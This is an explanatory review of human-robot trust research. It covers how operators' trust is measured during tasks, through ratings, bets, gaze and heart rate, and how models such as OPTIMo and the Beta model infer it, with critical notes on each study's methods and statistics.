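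Operators could switch at any time between an autonomous mode, in which the robot drove itself, and a shared mode, in which the operator drove with some protection against collisions. The researchers gave them enough other work that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. According to Yanco's *Designing Robots for Humans*, operators' pay depended on their speed, collisions, wrong turns and side tasks. After each wrong turn, an audio message gave the running total and the penalty.

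In some runs the robot became temporarily unreliable near the start, in the middle or towards the end. These drops affected people's trust, how often and when they changed modes, and how well they thought they had done. Lewis and colleagues report that trust scores on the questionnaire after each run fell most when the robot had failed in the middle or final part of the course. A designer with only those scores might conclude that early failures matter less.

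It was unclear whether mode changes could substitute for asking operators about their trust. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalysed the runs with drops in reliability and found that only 39 of 400 mode changes followed a warning. Among people who switched after a warning, those who let more warnings build up before switching reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in full autonomy (0.42). The researchers guess that people facing repeated failures can't tell the robot's errors from their own and settle for the easier mode. A simpler explanation may be that someone who rarely switches will spend long periods in autonomous mode and also hear more warnings between switches.

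In the follow-up, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues prompted operators during the run to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Twelve people took part in the main version. This time early failures stood out, lowering trust during the run in a way that largely did not show up in the final questionnaire. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), which credits Desai with the measure behind this finding, describes the loss of trust as dramatically greater after early failures than after later ones.

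### The area under the trust curve

That measure is the area under the trust curve. A counter starts at zero, rises by 1 for each "up", falls by 1 for each "down" and stays the same for "unchanged". The area is the sum of the counter's values at every prompt.

Suppose a run has ten prompts. One operator reports a drop in trust at prompts 1 and 2 and a recovery at prompts 9 and 10. Another reports the drop at prompts 7 and 8 and the recovery also at 9 and 10.

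| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early drop | −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −16 |
| Late drop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −4 |

Both operators end at zero, so their final ratings are the same. The area under the curve differs because the first operator distrusted the robot for most of the run.

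A report changes the counter at its own prompt and at every later one. If *r*ᵢ is the report at prompt *i* (+1, 0 or −1) and there are *n* prompts, the area is therefore

*A* = Σ (*n* + 1 − *i*) × *r*ᵢ

With ten prompts, a "down" at the first counts ten times and a "down" at the last counts once. The early drop gives −10 − 9 + 2 + 1 = −16, and the late one gives −4 − 3 + 2 + 1 = −4.

These weights complicate the finding about early failures. Suppose two operators react to a failure in the same way, by pressing "down" twice and never regaining trust. The area is −19 if the failure comes at prompts 1 and 2, and −7 if it comes at prompts 7 and 8. A larger area after an early failure could therefore mean that early failures reduce trust more, or only that more prompts remained after the loss of trust. The difference hardly matters to a designer who wants to know how much of a mission operators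 spend distrusting the robot. Testing whether early failures reduce trust more would require comparing how far trust falls over the same number of prompts after each failure, which in this example is two points in both cases.

Desai and colleagues also found that trust has inertia, meaning it lags behind changes in the robot's reliability. Lewis and colleagues describe a similar lag in older experiments by Lee and Moray, in which a process controller kept developing faults. Operators' trust reached its lowest point only after six trials, then slowly recovered even though the faults continued. A rating taken just after a failure may therefore understate the damage to trust, and one taken just after a repair may make the robot look worse than it now is.

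Some members of the same team looked more closely at recovery in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013). Twelve people walked beside a small robot and steered it through a maze of one-way paths taped onto a tarp, following directions on the robot's screen. An experimenter secretly supplied the directions, which were good on the first run, poor on the next two and good again on the last. Trust ratings fell and then mostly recovered, but while several people gave the first run a 10, nobody gave the last run a 10. With so few participants, the fall in ratings was not statistically significant.

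### Showing the robot's confidence

The 2013 experiment also had a version in which the robot displayed its confidence. Of the 16 participants, half saw one kind of indicator and half saw another. Yanco reports no difference in trust and a better division of control between operator and robot, but more workload and more mode switching.

People could change how they used the robot without changing how much they trusted it because a confidence display gives information about the next turn. An operator can still think the robot is fairly good overall and take over at the two or three places where its confidence falls. Lee and See would call this an increase in the specificity of trust. A study that measured only trust would have missed the display's benefit.

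The comparison was between different groups of people, though, and those who saw the display were 22 years old on average, compared with 37 for those who did not. Mason and colleagues found that older participants trusted robots less (a correlation of −0.61, again with only 12 people). If that holds more widely, the age gap could have hidden or exaggerated an effect of the display on trust. The project's report to its funder, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, instead describes the result as showing that status feedback can improve trust. In both accounts, the feedback added to the operator's work. Yanco advises showing feedback only when the robot is failing.

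### A trust scale for drone operators

The Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) uses Desai's idea of having operators rate their trust during the task, but it records the level of trust as well as changes in it. The scale runs from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust). Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) first tested it in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*. Their 28 participants directed four or eight simulated drones over Houston after an imaginary tornado, to find survivors and bring them water, food or medical supplies. The software suggested flight paths, alternating between good and poor ones every three minutes without warning. Some of the poor paths led into smoke.

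Participants rated their trust with three keys, which raised the rating by a point, lowered it or left it unchanged. They could press a key at any time, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after the last report. The researchers compared the latest rating with how participants responded to suggestions. They inferred high trust when a participant accepted a suggestion without reading it, moderately low trust when the participant read it first, and very low trust when the participant rejected it unread.

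Trust ratings were modestly related to behaviour, in the expected direction. Participants read about 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding. They accepted only 23 sets unread, so the evidence that high ratings go with unchecked acceptance comes from very few decisions. Hartzler and colleagues think the work was too easy, and people with time to check everything have little reason to rely on trust.

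First impressions mattered here too. During the first three minutes, trust ratings averaged 2.98 for people who got good suggestions and 2.66 for those who got poor ones. People who started with poor suggestions also rejected more good suggestions later in the mission.

### Fighter pilots and four drone aircraft

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used the scale in an F-16 training simulator. Their 28 participants directed four simulated drone aircraft on missions against enemy air defences. Fourteen were military pilots who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the others had almost no flying experience. The scale was on a tablet in the cockpit. Participants could use it at any time, and it began to blink after 45 seconds.

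Each mission had five radar signals, each of which could be a real target or a decoy. The system combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence figure, and participants were to treat anything above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could also open each drone's readings to check the figure. After each decision, participants received a report on whether they had been right.

The accuracy of the recommendations strongly affected trust. Ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions with better recommendations and 2.37 in the two with worse ones. These averages give more weight to ratings that participants entered soon after learning whether a decision was right, so they are sensitive to those outcomes but represent the quieter parts of a mission less well.

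Scielzo and Lin also conclude that the start of a mission anchored people's trust. In their account of the results, one mission had five accurate recommendations and another had none. A third began with three accurate recommendations and ended with two inaccurate ones, while a fourth began with three inaccurate and ended with two accurate. People trusted the mission that started well significantly more than the one that started badly, but it also had one more accurate recommendation, so order was not the only difference.

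Given the other comparisons, the order of the accurate recommendations explains trust better than their total number does. Trust was not significantly lower with three accurate recommendations at the start than with five, or significantly higher with two at the end than with none. With 28 people, however, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Another problem is that the paper's results section describes one mission as starting well, but its design table lists that mission as wholly inaccurate. The table is probably wrong, because otherwise participants would have highly trusted a system that was wrong every time. The claim about first impressions depends on the table being wrong.

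The ratings agreed fairly well with an established questionnaire that participants completed after each mission. The correlation was 0.59, which means the two measures share about a third of their variation. Scielzo and Lin had first merged the questionnaire's positive items because people answered them so similarly. The statistical test seems to have treated about 80 mission scores from 28 people as if each came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

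Participants followed more recommendations and identified more signals correctly in the missions with better recommendations. This suggests that they were doing more than just following the system's recommendations. Their in-flight trust ratings did not significantly predict compliance or accuracy, which is surprising because ratings and compliance both rose when recommendations improved. The questionnaire did predict compliance (correlation of 0.48) and accuracy (0.41).

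In their discussion, Scielzo and Lin describe both trust measures as related to performance, but their results support this only for the questionnaire. Even that link may reflect the questionnaire's timing, because participants already knew how the mission had gone when they answered, and those who had done well may have rated the system more favorably as a result. The rescue-drone study also found no meaningful link between performance and trust ratings made during the task.

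### Heart rate and gaze

Scielzo and Lin also hoped to find a physical sign of trust, so that future systems could gauge trust without asking for ratings. Participants wore a wrist sensor that measured heart rate and skin conductance. Much of the data was lost because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless signal and experimenters made mistakes. Only the pilots' heart data was usable.

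The researchers compared heart rate within 30 seconds of each report on a decision with heart rate during the rest of the mission. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, about 0.02 on a logarithmic scale where readings typically varied by 0.28. Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret, because surprise, effort or relief may change a pilot's heart rate when a report arrives, whatever the pilot thinks of the drones.

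Scielzo and Lin report that Air Combat Evolution, a programme at the US defence research agency DARPA to develop AI for dogfights, assessed pilots' trust from their behaviour, using eye tracking and how they used the AI's interface. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes a project with a similar aim. Software flew the aircraft in a simulated dogfight, and the pilot could take over at any time but had other tasks to do. Taylor lists takeovers and attention to those tasks as measures of trust, alongside eye tracking, heart rate and skin response. A pilot who trusts the software should be willing to look away from the fight to do the other tasks.

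Takeovers are easy to record, but a pilot may go through a whole fight without one. Gaze can be measured continuously without interrupting the pilot, but it is harder to interpret, because pilots may watch the software's display when they distrust it, when they have nothing else to do, or when something on it moves. Movement on the display was a practical problem in Taylor's project because the software reassessed the fight several times a second, and the designers had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. Taylor also warns that a display can reduce trust even when the software flies well.

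In 2024, Gibbs and colleagues used the ratings from the rescue-drone experiment to train a preliminary model that classified people's trust from where they looked. If such models work, operators might have to rate the machine only while the model is being trained. But because the model learns to predict ratings, it will reproduce any flaws in them.

### What a rating measures

Asking operators to rate their trust takes time and attention. With a blinking request every 45 seconds, a 15-minute mission could include 20 requests. At two seconds each, answering them would take only about 4% of the mission, but a request may arrive while the pilot is avoiding a hostile boat. In the rescue-drone experiment, participants ignored the prompts too often, and a researcher had to remind them aloud. Hartzler and colleagues accept that this added an unknown amount of work. They still describe the disruption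 as minimal, although everyone in the experiment gave ratings, so there was no group without ratings to compare them with.

The prompts may also change the trust they are meant to measure. Someone who has to consider whether to trust the machine every 45 seconds is probably less likely to forget about the question. An experiment with frequent ratings might therefore find less complacency than there would be in ordinary use of the same system.

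Letting operators choose when to rate their trust avoids some of this. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024), people directed a robot arm that sorted cargo on a simulated International Space Station, and they could move a trust slider at any moment. The researchers used the time between each of the arm's actions and the next rating to work out what had prompted the rating. But when the slider doesn't move, the operator's trust may be steady, or the operator may be too busy to update it. Hartzler and colleagues assume that each rating holds until the next one. That assumption is least safe in a crisis, when trust may change fastest and people have the least time to report it.

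Pilots may also use the rating scale differently, so two who hold the same opinion of a drone may rate it 3 and 4. Desai's up-or-down reports partly avoid this problem because everyone starts at zero, but they can hide real differences. A collision and a slight hesitation can each lower the score by one point, and two operators with very different starting levels of trust can produce identical curves. Designers cannot subtract the numbers from either method from the machine's reliability. For example, a rating of 4 out of 5 does not mean that the operator expects the machine to be right 80% of the time.

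Operators can also report their trust accurately but misjudge how often the robot succeeds, which leaves their trust miscalibrated. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) examined this problem with a simulated robot that sorted objects into two groups in virtual reality.

I would count a result from the 2012 robot-driving experiment as the most awkward for anyone who wants to act on ratings.

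Desai and colleagues analysed which features of the robot, the person and the scenario were associated with trust, and found that operators tied trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. In the maze study, for example, one participant misread the task, went the wrong way and gave the robot low ratings for bad directions, although it was recommending the most efficient route.

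If a system lowers a robot's autonomy whenever the operator's rating falls, an operator who steers badly, hits a box and rates the robot lower would have to do even more of the steering. Hartzler and colleagues suggest asking operators separately about their self-confidence, which would help a system recognise such cases but add a second question to every prompt.

When the stakes are high, operators may keep relying on a machine even after giving it a low rating. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot guided people around a real building, sometimes by a roundabout route, before a staged fire emergency. Even people who had rated it a poor guide followed it during the emergency. In an earlier simulated version, by contrast, people who gave a robot low ratings were less likely to follow it.

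### Betting on the robot

*Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used bets to give people a financial reason to predict a robot's success carefully. In the online study, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm trying to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin flip, and they lost the $2 if their choice failed. They also rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5.

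The researchers combined the two answers into a score by making the confidence rating positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, which gave a range from −5 to 5 with no zero. They then measured how much the score changed after a first video that showed either a success or one of several failures.

| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
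| Pushed the bottle instead of gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |
| Put the bottle in the trash | +1.31 |

The evidence that the kinds of failure differed was weak once the researchers corrected for running several tests. Still, 42% of the people who saw the thermos video thought the robot had succeeded. Betting gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about what happened, just as a programmer may be sincerely confident in code that contains an unnoticed fault.

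Trust recovered quickly. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, 95% of participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower than the rest, at 3.88 compared with 4.58. The participants seem more forgiving of early failures than Desai's operators were, but the situations were very different. Desai's operators were driving the robot under time pressure, and its wrong turns could reduce their pay on the same run. The online participants watched one failure and then two successes.

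Violette and colleagues call their measure strictly objective, but that is true only of the bet. The confidence rating supplies most of the detail in the score, yet it has no effect on the payment. The bet alone shows only whether someone thinks the robot's chance of success is better than a coin toss. If *p* is the person's estimate of that chance, the expected loss is $2 × (1 − *p*) for betting on the robot and $1 for betting on the coin, so the robot is the better bet whenever *p* is above 0.5.

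If a robot succeeds 80% of the time, an operator who expects 60% under-trusts it and one who expects 95% over-trusts it. Both should bet on the robot over the coin, so that bet can't distinguish them. A set of lotteries with different odds could tell them apart. Someone who prefers the robot to a 70% chance of keeping the money, but prefers an 80% chance to the robot, presumably expects it to succeed between 70% and 80% of the time. This estimate is on the same scale as the robot's reliability, unlike a rating of 4 out of 5. Some people would still favour the lottery because they know its odds, which would make their trust look lower than it is.

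Several such choices would take far longer than pressing a key, so they would work better between missions than in the cockpit. Researchers could use them to check what each pilot's in-flight ratings mean. One pilot might give a 4 to a system they expect to be right 70% of the time, while another might give a 4 to one they expect to be right 90% of the time. A warning that appears at the same rating for both pilots would then come too early for one or too late for the other.

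## Models that infer an operator's trust from behaviour and ratings

Between ratings, a system has to estimate the operator's trust. If a drone has misidentified two targets in the past 30 seconds and the pilot has taken over the controls, the pilot's trust has probably fallen, whatever the last rating was. A trust model uses events like these to update its estimate, so the system can respond without interrupting the pilot for another rating.

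### OPTIMo

Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek, roboticists at McGill University, introduced the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo) in 2015. They designed it for a person who supervises an autonomous robot and occasionally takes over the steering. Xu's *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (2016) describes the model in full and updates its results.

OPTIMo represents trust as a hidden variable, a number from 0 (complete distrust) to 1 (absolute trust) that nobody can observe directly. It links this number to data a computer can record through a dynamic Bayesian network, which specifies which quantities affect which others, and how strongly, at each step in time. In OPTIMo, the robot's performance affects trust, and trust affects what the operator does and reports. The software can therefore infer the operator's probable level of trust from their actions. The main version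 does this every three seconds.

| Input | What it records | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The robot's own estimate, based on how often its software fails to find a path to follow | Every step |
| Intervention | Whether the operator steered by hand | Every step |
| Outside cause | Whether the task had just changed, so that the operator had to steer | Every step |
| Reported change | Trust up, down or unchanged | When the operator presses a button |
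| Absolute rating | Trust on a full scale | Occasionally |

The estimate is a spread of probabilities, which the software stores in 300 narrow bins between 0 and 1. At each step, the robot's performance first shifts this spread. The expected new level of trust is

*t*ₖ = *t*ₖ₋₁ + *b* + *g* × *p*ₖ + *d* × (*p*ₖ − *p*ₖ₋₁)

where *p* is performance, from 0 (failing) to 1 (working well), and *b*, *g* and *d* are numbers fitted to the operator. The last term captures the reaction to a sudden change. The software also widens the spread slightly, because people don't react to the same event in exactly the same way each time.

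The software then reweights every bin by how well it explains what the operator just did. The arithmetic is easier to follow with only two levels of trust. Suppose there is a 20% chance that trust is low, and that this operator intervenes in 60% of steps when trust is low and in 10% when it is high. After an intervention, the chance that trust is low rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

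A reported drop in trust similarly adds weight to bins in which trust has just fallen. An absolute rating moves the estimate only part of the way to the rated value, because the model allows for some noise in ratings. It also allows for accidental button presses, which several participants in Xu's experiment admitted to.

For one participant, the fitted values of *b*, *g* and *d* were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029. Three seconds of steady good performance therefore raised estimated trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds lowered it by 0.0089. A minute of continuous failure would therefore lower estimated trust by about 0.18.

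Xu tested the model on data from 21 robotics researchers, mostly graduate students. They supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths, coastlines and the edges of a fjord, and could take over with a gamepad. An on-screen icon and a vibration prompted them to report changes in trust every five to ten seconds, and they gave an absolute trust rating after each of ten short sessions. Xu fitted the model separately to each person's first five sessions and used it to predict their ratings in the other five.

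The root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 0.16 on the scale from 0 to 1. Errors below are also root-mean-square unless stated otherwise. A version that updated once per session had a lower error of 0.12. Predicted and actual ratings were significantly correlated for only 7 of the 21 people, partly because each person supplied just five test ratings. With so few ratings, a correlation had to exceed about 0.8 to count as significant, even at Xu's lenient threshold.

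A running total of the up-and-down reports, like Desai's, is a more revealing comparison. It correlated significantly with the ratings for 8 people and, although it gives no absolute level of trust, it seems to have followed the rises and falls about as well as OPTIMo did. Because OPTIMo's predictions also used those reports, the test doesn't show how well the model would predict trust from performance and interventions alone, which is all a system would have once operators stopped reporting.

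### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, left the operator's behaviour out altogether. Their model uses the machine's record of successes and failures, along with any ratings the operator gives. It keeps two running totals, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. A success adds a weight *s* to α, and a failure adds a weight *f* to β:

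- after a success, α becomes α + *s* and β stays the same
- after a failure, β becomes β + *f* and α stays the same

Estimated trust is α / (α + β), the mean of a Beta distribution. The totals α and β determine the shape of this probability curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and narrows as they grow.

Suppose an operator starts with α = 6 and β = 2, a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3. Estimated trust is 6/8, or 0.75. One failure raises β to 5, and trust falls to 6/11, or about 0.55. Trust returns to 0.75 only after nine successes in a row, which raise α to 15. The table compares this operator with one who has the same starting trust and weights but ten times as much experience.

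| | New operator: α, β | Trust | Experienced operator: α, β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6, 2 | 0.75 | 60, 20 | 0.75 |
| After one failure | 6, 5 | 0.55 | 60, 23 | 0.72 |
| After three successes | 9, 5 | 0.64 | 63, 23 | 0.73 |
| After six successes | 12, 5 | 0.71 | 66, 23 | 0.74 |
| After nine successes | 15, 5 | 0.75 | 69, 23 | 0.75 |

The experienced operator's trust barely falls, but it also takes nine successes to recover. In general, an operator whose trust was *t* before a failure needs (*f*/*s*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) successes to regain that level, however long they have worked with the machine. With the same weights, an operator whose trust was 0.9 would need 27 successes.

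Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three patterns from earlier experiments, which Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) call continuity, negativity bias and stabilisation in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Continuity means that trust now depends on trust a moment ago, which holds here because the totals carry over. Negativity bias means that failures usually change trust more than successes do, which the model reproduces when *f* is larger than *s*. Stabilisation means that trust settles with experience, which happens here because each new event becomes a smaller part of the totals.

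Yang and colleagues also measured the negativity bias directly. Seventy-five people tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Correct advice raised their trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points out of 100 on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. A failure weight of three is therefore plausible. But the model doesn't produce the bias at every level of trust. With α = 2 and β = 6, a success raises trust by 0.08 and a failure lowers it by only 0.07, because trust is already low.

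Where trust settles depends on the weights as well as on the machine. If the machine's reliability is *r*, estimated trust approaches

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, estimated trust is 0.57 for a machine that is right 80% of the time and 0.75 for one that is right 90% of the time. The estimate matches reliability only if the two weights are equal or the machine always succeeds or always fails. A system that subtracted reliability from estimated trust would therefore keep classifying this operator as under-trusting. But the operator may know how often the machine fails and give failures more weight, which is sensible if a failure does a lot of damage.

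Guo and Yang fit the model by finding the four numbers (the starting values of α and β and the two weights) that make the operator's own ratings most likely, while favouring values that were common among earlier operators. They tested it on data from 39 people who had steered four simulated drones while looking for threats with the help of an imperfect detector, and had rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the researchers learned the typical values from the other 38, gave the model that person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and predicted the rest.

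The average error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for an older time-series model by Lee and Moray and 0.139 for OPTIMo. The comparison is unfair to OPTIMo, because the researchers removed its behavioural inputs so that all three models used the same information. They also did not compare the models with the simplest rule, assuming that the last rating still holds. Most participants' trust levelled off after the early trials, so this rule might have done quite well.

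More frequent ratings reduced the error, from 0.085 with a rating on every 25th trial to 0.059 with one on every second trial. The model also requires immediate feedback on whether each task succeeded, and it assumes that the machine's reliability stays the same. A simulated threat detector meets both conditions, but they are harder to meet for a coding agent whose mistakes may not surface for weeks.

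### Three kinds of operator

Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types using only two measures, the model's prediction error, which varied a lot from person to person, and the participant's average (logarithmic) trust. "Bayesian decision makers" had trust that followed the model, and "oscillators" had trust that swung widely. "Disbelievers" never came to trust the drones, and four of them almost always reported very low trust. Because the sorting depends on prediction error, oscillators are partly defined by how badly this model predicts their trust, and a better model might shrink the group.

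Yang's group found the same types in later studies. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, had 45 people search 100 simulated houses with a drone that advised when to send in an armoured robot first. The researchers refitted the Beta model to each person during the task, with an error of 0.127. Oscillators were again the hardest to predict and reported more frustration than the Bayesian decision makers. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the three types among 130 people using a less accurate detector, which was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Because all these studies used closely related methods, they are weaker evidence that people naturally fall into three types than three independent discoveries would be.

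In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (October 2025), Williams, Chapman and colleagues had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants used a slider to spread the robots out, which made the search faster, or bring them together, which made it more thorough. They reported each rise or fall in their trust, and each report moved their trust score by 5 percentage points. The simulation paused if they reported nothing for 45 seconds.

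Their model updates trust with a linear equation:

*T*ₖ₊₁ = *A* × *T*ₖ + *B* × *P*ₖ + *G*

*P* is the robots' performance, which compares how fast they have recently found survivors with their record over the whole session. *A* sets how much of the current trust carries over, *B* sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and *G* is a constant term. The model is called switched linear because *A*, *B* and *G* take one set of values when the robots do worse than expected and another when they do better. Extra settings near 0% and 100% keep trust within the scale. Because it treats good and bad performance separately, the model can represent people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, or the reverse, which a single linear equation could not.

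The researchers grouped people by their two values of *A*. They classed 59.2% as ambivalent (similar values in good and bad times), 32.6% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust, slow to gain it) and 8.2% as optimistic (quick to gain trust, slow to lose it). These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and only 4 people out of 49, so two participants seem to be missing from the grouping.

The negativity bias is therefore an average, and most people in this study didn't clearly show it in their values of *A*. The labels need some caution, however, because *B* is negative in both good and bad times in the pessimistic group's equation, so finding survivors faster directly lowers predicted trust. The equation may be fitting a gradual drift in these people's reports that had little to do with the robots' performance.

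### Population and personal models

A population model, fitted to pooled data from all operators, can estimate a new operator's trust before they have rated anything, but the estimate will be badly wrong for unusual people. If typical starting trust is 0.75, the model will assign that value to a disbeliever too. If the machine is right half the time, a system using this estimate may warn the disbeliever against over-trust they don't have.

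A personal model adds the operator's own starting point and reactions, which it has to learn from ratings. It can fit poorly when there are only a few. Xu fitted Lee and Moray's time-series model to individual operators and to data pooled across operators, using the same inputs. The personal versions had an average error of 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the pooled version. The personal versions probably overfitted, because each had only five absolute ratings to learn from.

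Williams and colleagues suspect the same problem in their own personal models. They trained the models on one session and tested them on the next, and people's reactions differed between the two. Models for the pessimistic and optimistic groups had a lower worst-case error than the personal models, and all three group models had a lower worst-case error than the population model. They conclude that assigning a new operator to a group may work better than fitting a model from scratch. But the worst error among 4 or 16 people tends to be lower than the worst among everyone, even if the group models are no better. Comparing average errors for the same people under each model would have been more convincing.

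Guo and Yang's method starts from a typical operator and adjusts to the individual as ratings arrive, so a single odd rating has limited effect. Increasing the initial training from 5 trials to 40 lowered the error only from 0.076 to 0.068. A short training session may therefore be enough, at least if the operator keeps giving occasional ratings afterwards.

Chung and Yang tried to personalise the estimate before the task began. They gave participants a long personality and attitude survey and used seven of its measures to predict each person's type, with 70% accuracy. Disbelievers tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect less of the technology. Always guessing the most common type would achieve some of that 70% accuracy without the survey. The survey would also misclassify about three in ten operators, so their own ratings during the task should soon override its prediction.

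### What an intervention can mean

OPTIMo's distinctive input is the operator's interventions, and there is good reason to use them. In Xu's experiment, the share of time people spent steering by hand was strongly related to their trust ratings, much more so than the robot's failures were. Operators also provide this data without any extra effort.

A supervisor might push the stick for several reasons while a drone is following a coastline towards the mouth of a river. They may distrust the drone in general. They may be curious how it will respond, and *Trust as Extended Control* (2021) describes such curiosity as a way of reducing uncertainty about a robot and links it to industrial accidents. They may have nothing else to do and prefer steering to watching. Or they may know that this drone is excellent on coastlines but tends to turn up rivers by mistake. In that last case, the intervention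 is a correct judgement about one stretch of the route and evidence of good calibration, so a system that responded by trying to win back the supervisor's trust would discourage the kind of intervention it should encourage.

These alternatives make an intervention weaker evidence of low trust. In the earlier example, an intervention raised the chance of low trust from 20% to 60%. If the route has many river mouths, even a trusting supervisor might intervene in 30% of steps instead of 10%. An intervention would then raise the chance to only 33%, but a model fitted on a simpler route would still estimate 60%.

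OPTIMo can allow for another explanation when someone records it. For the participant whose numbers appear above, the probability of an intervention is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), with

*x* = 131.2 − 157.1 × *t* − 9887 × (change in *t*) + 83.84 × (outside cause)

The outside-cause variable is 1 if the task has just changed and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, an intervention is nearly certain even at full trust, so it provides almost no evidence about trust. When it is 0 and trust is steady at 0.95, the formula gives an intervention a probability of about one in 70 million. If this operator steered out of curiosity, the model could account for it only by a fall in trust. The fall at each step could be tiny, but a minute of curious steering contains 20 steps, and the effects would add up.

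Xu's task probably made interventions unusually easy to interpret. Participants earned points at a tenth of the normal rate while steering by hand, so they had little reason to do it for fun. Interventions may be harder to interpret when operators aren't penalised for taking over. A designer could ask for a reason after each takeover, which would cover causes besides a change of task but bring back the interruptions that the model was supposed to avoid.

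Chung and Yang left behaviour out of their grouping because workload and other circumstances also affect what people do. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) also relies on people's own reports.

*Why not both?* (2023) gives some evidence of the gap between trust and reliance in people who made predictions with help from an AI model. On trials where participants switched answers after seeing the AI's, their reliance score was 33% higher, but their trust score was only 5.5% higher. Software that treated switching as a direct measure of trust would have greatly exaggerated the difference in trust.

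The absence of an intervention is no easier to interpret than an intervention. A driver may leave the car in control because they trust it or because they have lost track of the road. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) separates trust from readiness because someone can willingly hand over control and be unable to take it back. A model based only on whether the driver's hands are off the wheel might infer high trust in both cases, though the driver who has lost track of the road needs help much more urgently.

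### Predicting a rating and judging it

A model can predict ratings perfectly even if the operator's trust is unwarranted, and it may predict well because it reproduces people's mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that trust in the aid fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored the same kind of advice and stayed right. Trust rose by 1.9 points when correct advice led participants to change a wrong answer to a right one, and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right answer. The difference between the gains is defensible, because advice is more useful to someone who needs it. The difference between the losses is harder to justify, since the aid was equally wrong in both cases and the participants decided whether to follow it. Including this effect in a model would make its predictions of ratings more accurate, but would not make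 it a better guide to how much trust the aid deserved.

Bhat and colleagues' version of the Beta model similarly counts the drone's advice as a success if following it turned out better than ignoring it at that house. Suppose four houses in ten contain a threat and the drone sensibly recommends sending the armoured robot into all ten. The model records six failures, because the robot only wasted time in the six houses without a threat. This scoring matches how people reacted, since their trust often fell after such outcomes, but it penalises the drone for being careful.

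The disbelievers in that experiment had low trust in the drone throughout, although its advice was right about 85% of the time. The model predicted their trust ratings with small errors, as it did for the people who trusted the drone.

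## A drone inspection experiment that warned operators when they relied too much

A system can also respond to over-trust without predicting anyone's ratings. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) had people look for potholes in a road with a simulated drone. Their software recorded only whether each person let the drone inspect a stretch of road or inspected it by eye. When someone kept relying on the drone while it was working badly, the software showed a trust calibration cue without changing the drone's behavior. Such a cue is a message or signal meant to make an operator reconsider how much to rely on a machine.

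### Inferring over-trust from a choice

Let *A* be the probability that the drone's automatic inspection is right, and *M* the probability that the operator's manual inspection is right. The operator has an estimate of each, *a* and *m*. In the usual sense, an operator over-trusts the drone when *a* is greater than *A*, but software can't observe *a*. Okamura and Yamada therefore compare the drone with the operator:

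- over-trust: *a* > *m* and *M* > *A*
- under-trust: *a* < *m* and *M* < *A*

An over-trusting operator thinks the drone is the better inspector when the operator is actually better. Someone who chooses automatic inspection presumably believes that *a* > *m*, so the software can use that choice instead of measuring trust directly. The only other information it needs is whether *M* or *A* is larger.

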